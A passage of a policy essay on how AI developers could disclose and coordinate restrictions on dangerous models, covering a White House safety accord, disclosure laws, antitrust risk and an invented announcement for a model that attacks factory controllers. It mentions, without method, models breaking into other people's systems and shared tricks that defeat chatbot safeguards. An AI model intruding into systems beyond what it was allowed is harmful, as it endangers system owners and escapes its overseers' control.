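*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the two-page text. Under the accord, a developer should monitor what its models can do, check that they behave as intended, and keep them out of other people's systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor should verify that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of this is legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding.

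Information therefore goes up to the board, and the four layers do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings. Several of the same companies promised more in 2023, when their commitments included public reports on their systems' capabilities and limitations (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*). The signatories of the new Accord wrote that each company should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), but each company has to work out how to do that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that feels obliged to project optimism will find it awkward to disclose that its model breaks into other people's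 computers.

On 4 October, Trump announced a body to oversee the government's side, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The body, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window that should end in mid-February. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the body had asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Public communication is not one of the three areas.

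On 3 December the task force and the companies added dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit has taken place.

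The White House statement about that meeting also addressed encryption. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that the recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. But the agencies had consulted technology companies in making that assessment, so at least some of the companies were probably endorsing a conclusion they had helped reach, and their agreement would not be fully independent evidence for it.

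### Warnings between companies, and outsiders with access

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could endanger public safety. For example, if OpenAI finds a trick that defeats most chatbots' safeguards, it can warn its competitors before criminals hear of it. The companies share this information in confidence, so they can be frank, but outsiders cannot see whether a warning went out.

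The Forum and the Accord cover different companies. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but were not among the six companies in the Forum's agreement. Nvidia did promise in 2023 to share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). A warning meant for every leading American developer would therefore have to go to the companies on both lists.

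Government testers can see models before the public does. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, following agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. These testers could briefly confirm a developer's claim if their superiors allowed it.

Evaluators placed inside a company can see even more, but what they may say depends on their contracts. METR, one of the organisations now working inside Anthropic, evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement. It stated in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, and that this was not true of its other reports. Because METR disclosed this, readers could at least take it into account.

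| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Who may speak publicly | What binds them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Six developers and the administration | Plans for controls and audits | The White House and each company | A voluntary promise |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members, within the limits of confidentiality | Their agreement with each other |
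| Embedded evaluators | A developer and the outsiders it invites | Internal systems and test results | The evaluators, as far as their contract allows | The contract |
| Expert review groups such as CIRG | A discoverer and independent specialists | Draft findings | The specialists, after the agreed date | Any confidentiality terms they accept |

### What companies must disclose

A developer cannot choose its words entirely freely, since several laws require it to disclose some things and forbid it to misstate others.

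| Law | What the public gets | What authorities get | What a company must not misstate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report when a company deploys a new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents | Catastrophic risk, and compliance with its own framework |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents | Information the European Commission asks for |
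| US securities law | Regular reports and notice of certain events | The same filings | Facts that matter to investors |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a misleading statement about that risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

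SB 53 also lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible rule even for withheld findings the law does not cover.

The EU places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. A company planning to sell such a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass that level, which can be long before launch. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also send the Commission a safety report on each such model, but they need to publish a summary only if this helps to assess or reduce the risk. A company that gives the Commission misleading information can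 be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 and the EU AI Act give the public the most information about models that companies release. A model kept inside the company, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, does not trigger SB 53's public report, and the EU Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Under SB 53, giving outsiders limited access to a model is not deployment if the main purpose is for them to evaluate it, but it generally is if they receive it for their own work.

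Under US securities law, a company may stay silent about many things, but it may not tell investors a half-truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court compared silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child admitting only that he had dessert. Suppose a developer announces a two-month delay for safety tests and leaves out that its data centre is also two months late. If investors would care about the data centre, the announcement may be illegal even though every word is true.

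False denials are riskier than silence. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied being in merger talks, and the US Supreme Court held that such denials could mislead investors. The Court treated "no comment" as equivalent to saying nothing. A listed developer can therefore decline to discuss a rumour, provided its silence does not make an earlier statement misleading.

Listed companies must also not give important news to favoured investors first. They may brief people who have agreed to keep it confidential, such as engineers repairing a flaw, but those people may not trade on it. Publishing when stock markets are closed gives investors time to read the news before trading shares, but not before trading bitcoin, which trades all weekend. Anthropic and OpenAI published their statement on a Saturday.

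### Explaining together and delaying together

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler wasn't fined because it had revealed the cartel. An agreement between two AI developers not to launch before March would raise the same problem, since customers would lose the benefit of competition until then.

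Good intentions may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

A joint explanation is different because it does not have to restrict anything. If each company has already decided what to do, customers lose nothing when the companies describe the danger in the same words. The risk comes from the meetings where they write the text. Companies can reduce it by recording their own decisions beforehand and keeping prices, computing capacity and future launch dates out of the discussion. A joint text is still not automatically safe, since the carmakers' settlement also placed limits on their joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

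A shared safety test falls in between. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such a standard against any harm to competition, so companies have a better case if each applies the test itself and sets its own launch date. A private request from an official offers little legal protection. If the administration did ask three companies to pause their cryptographic research, as VandeHei reported, each could safely have decided for itself whether to comply, but an agreement among them to do so could have created legal risk. A waiting period required by law, which Amodei wants, would avoid that risk because the companies would be obeying a rule.

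### A procedure for announcing a restriction

The procedure below is a synthesis of the earlier cases, except where it names an organisation whose practice it follows.

1. Agree on common terms before there is anything to announce. "Delay" should come with the stage that is late, whether training, release or internal use, and "immediate" with a period, such as the next 12 months. The terms also have to make sense to the public. Trump's order, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), gave the government a common term by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, had to explain that it refers broadly to AI. Many people use that word for a machine far cleverer than any human, so an official notice about "SI" could alarm them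 needlessly.

2. List the people to notify, with a date for each. CERT/CC's order, which starts with the makers of the faulty part, works where somebody can repair the problem. Where nobody can, the best substitutes are the bodies that already pass security warnings around an industry, such as those run by American banks and hospitals. The list should include any authority to which the law requires a report.

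3. Write a short holding statement before notifying anyone, and have every party approve it. It could be as plain as this: "We are testing a model that has raised a security concern. Customers do not need to do anything now. We will publish more by noon on Friday." Anthropic could have used something like it when the Mythos files leaked in March. Somebody has to check regularly that each sentence is still true.

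4. Put the facts that all parties accept on one page, and record who knows each fact at first hand. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI is a fair model for length. Where only one party can vouch for a fact, the text should attribute it to that party. Opinions belong in separate statements.

5. Write separate advice for each audience from that page. Each version should name its intended readers and explain why other people are getting different advice. "Government systems must move first because some of their secrets have to last for decades" would have helped on 2 December.

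6. Get outside confirmation. Partnership on AI's proposed pool of specialists would do, if its members could choose their own samples and publish their disagreements. Reviewers should also mark what they have not checked. CIRG did this when it attributed to Anthropic, and did not present as its own finding, the claim that ordinary computers had gained no better attack on the main lattice systems.

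7. Name the date of the next update and keep to it, even if nothing has changed. Partnership on AI recommended review dates, and Anthropic promised a report on Project Glasswing within 90 days. An update should show any wording it replaces.

The holding statement comes early because the chance of a leak rises quickly as the list grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 people and 87% with 200. A developer with only two days to prepare can postpone the tailored advice for investors, but it still needs the holding statement.

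### An announcement for an invented model

Suppose a company called Alder Labs finds that its new model, Heron, is very good at attacking the small computers that control factory machines. It could publish this on 18 January 2027:

> Alder Labs is giving its new model, Heron, only to 30 companies that make factory controllers. Heron can write working attacks on many of these devices, and we want the makers to repair them first. We do not know whether a criminal could use Heron to stop a real factory. Our own staff may use it only for testing and repairs. In our tests, Heron broke into 23 of 40 controllers, while Wren, the model we sell now, broke into 2. Engineers at Marlow College chose another 12 controllers, and Heron broke into 7. They think we overrate the danger to factories that keep controllers off the internet. Their report is out today. We could ask them to remove dangerous details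 from it, but not to change their conclusions. The limit will last until at least 15 March. After that, we will lift it once Marlow's engineers have spent 500 hours trying to make Heron attack a controller and failed. We will publish their results on 15 March, whether or not Heron has passed. Nothing changes for Wren users. We recommend that factories install their controller makers' updates and disconnect controllers from the internet where they can. Waiting will cost us sales, though the 30 companies are also getting an early look at a product we hope to sell them. We made this decision without consulting other AI developers.

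A journalist can shorten the first sentence to a headline without misstating Alder's decision. Alder also admits its main doubt in the first paragraph, as OpenAI could have done with its doubts about GPT-2. Some readers will take the warning less seriously as a result, and they should, because Alder does not know how a real attack would go.

Marlow's success rate of 58% is almost the same as Alder's. But with only 12 devices, the true rate for controllers of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The check supports the claim that Heron can attack many controllers, but not the precise figure. Marlow's criticism may be more useful to a factory owner, who can act on it the same day.

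Alder named controllers, so attackers now know which kind of device to look at. That risk seems reasonable here, since factory owners need to know which devices to disconnect, and the makers can repair most flaws with updates. Anthropic and OpenAI had a stronger reason not to name the affected encryption, because organisations need months or years to replace it.

The announcement has weaknesses that a critic could exploit. The figure of five hundred hours is arbitrary, and Alder and Marlow could later disagree about what counts as an attack, so they should publish the test's rules before it starts. A competitor might also release a similar model in February. The restriction would then protect factories much less, and Alder would need to update readers before March.

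### Objections to speaking together

A common message can hide disagreement. Companies drafting a joint text tend to settle on words that the least willing signatory can accept, so readers don't learn what the others wanted to say. This is the easiest objection to meet. The American biosecurity board published its 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's bird flu paper along with the minority's reasons, and people could still follow its advice. Companies can likewise agree only on facts and publish their differing judgements beside them, though a company that depends on an official's goodwill may still keep its disagreement to itself.

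Coordination may also protect companies that are already large. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for coordinated action with the private sector and said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". In August, leading developers met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the text private, which displeased smaller developers. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't follow it, and if it announces a restriction in its own way, it may look less responsible than a rival that helped write the framework.

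Publishing the procedure and opening it to any developer with a sufficiently powerful model would remove much of that advantage. Small developers might still need public money or a shared auditor, because a $2 million audit is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but takes a tenth of a $20 million budget.

The concentration of knowledge is harder to fix. While a finding is secret, a few companies and one government can use it and everyone else is exposed. The NSA has a reason to want some weaknesses to last, because it also breaks foreign codes. Under a process the US government published in 2017, agencies weigh whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use, but outsiders rarely learn the decision in a particular case. Companies could limit the problem by setting a final publication date before they tell any government, and by telling more than one, but they cannot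 remove it while the finding stays secret.

Other countries have their own reasons for suspicion. The US government cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June. Cryptographers also remember Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted as a standard. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the agency had built a back door into it, and NIST then advised people to stop using it. A foreign engineer may therefore trust an encryption method less if the NSA recommends it alongside American companies than if the companies recommend it alone. The NSA's briefing of British officials helped, and a check by cryptographers in several countries who had seen the attack would help more. But American officials might well refuse to let foreign cryptographers see a secret attack on encryption, and they could use export controls to prevent this.

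Finally, if laboratories repeat the same mistaken claim, they will all be wrong. A laboratory that signs another's analysis without checking it adds no evidence, even though the public sees two names. The laboratories should therefore finish their separate checks before drafting a joint text, and keep a record of who checked what. They should also agree in advance that any laboratory that finds an error may publish a correction without waiting for the others, and send it to everyone who received the original warning.
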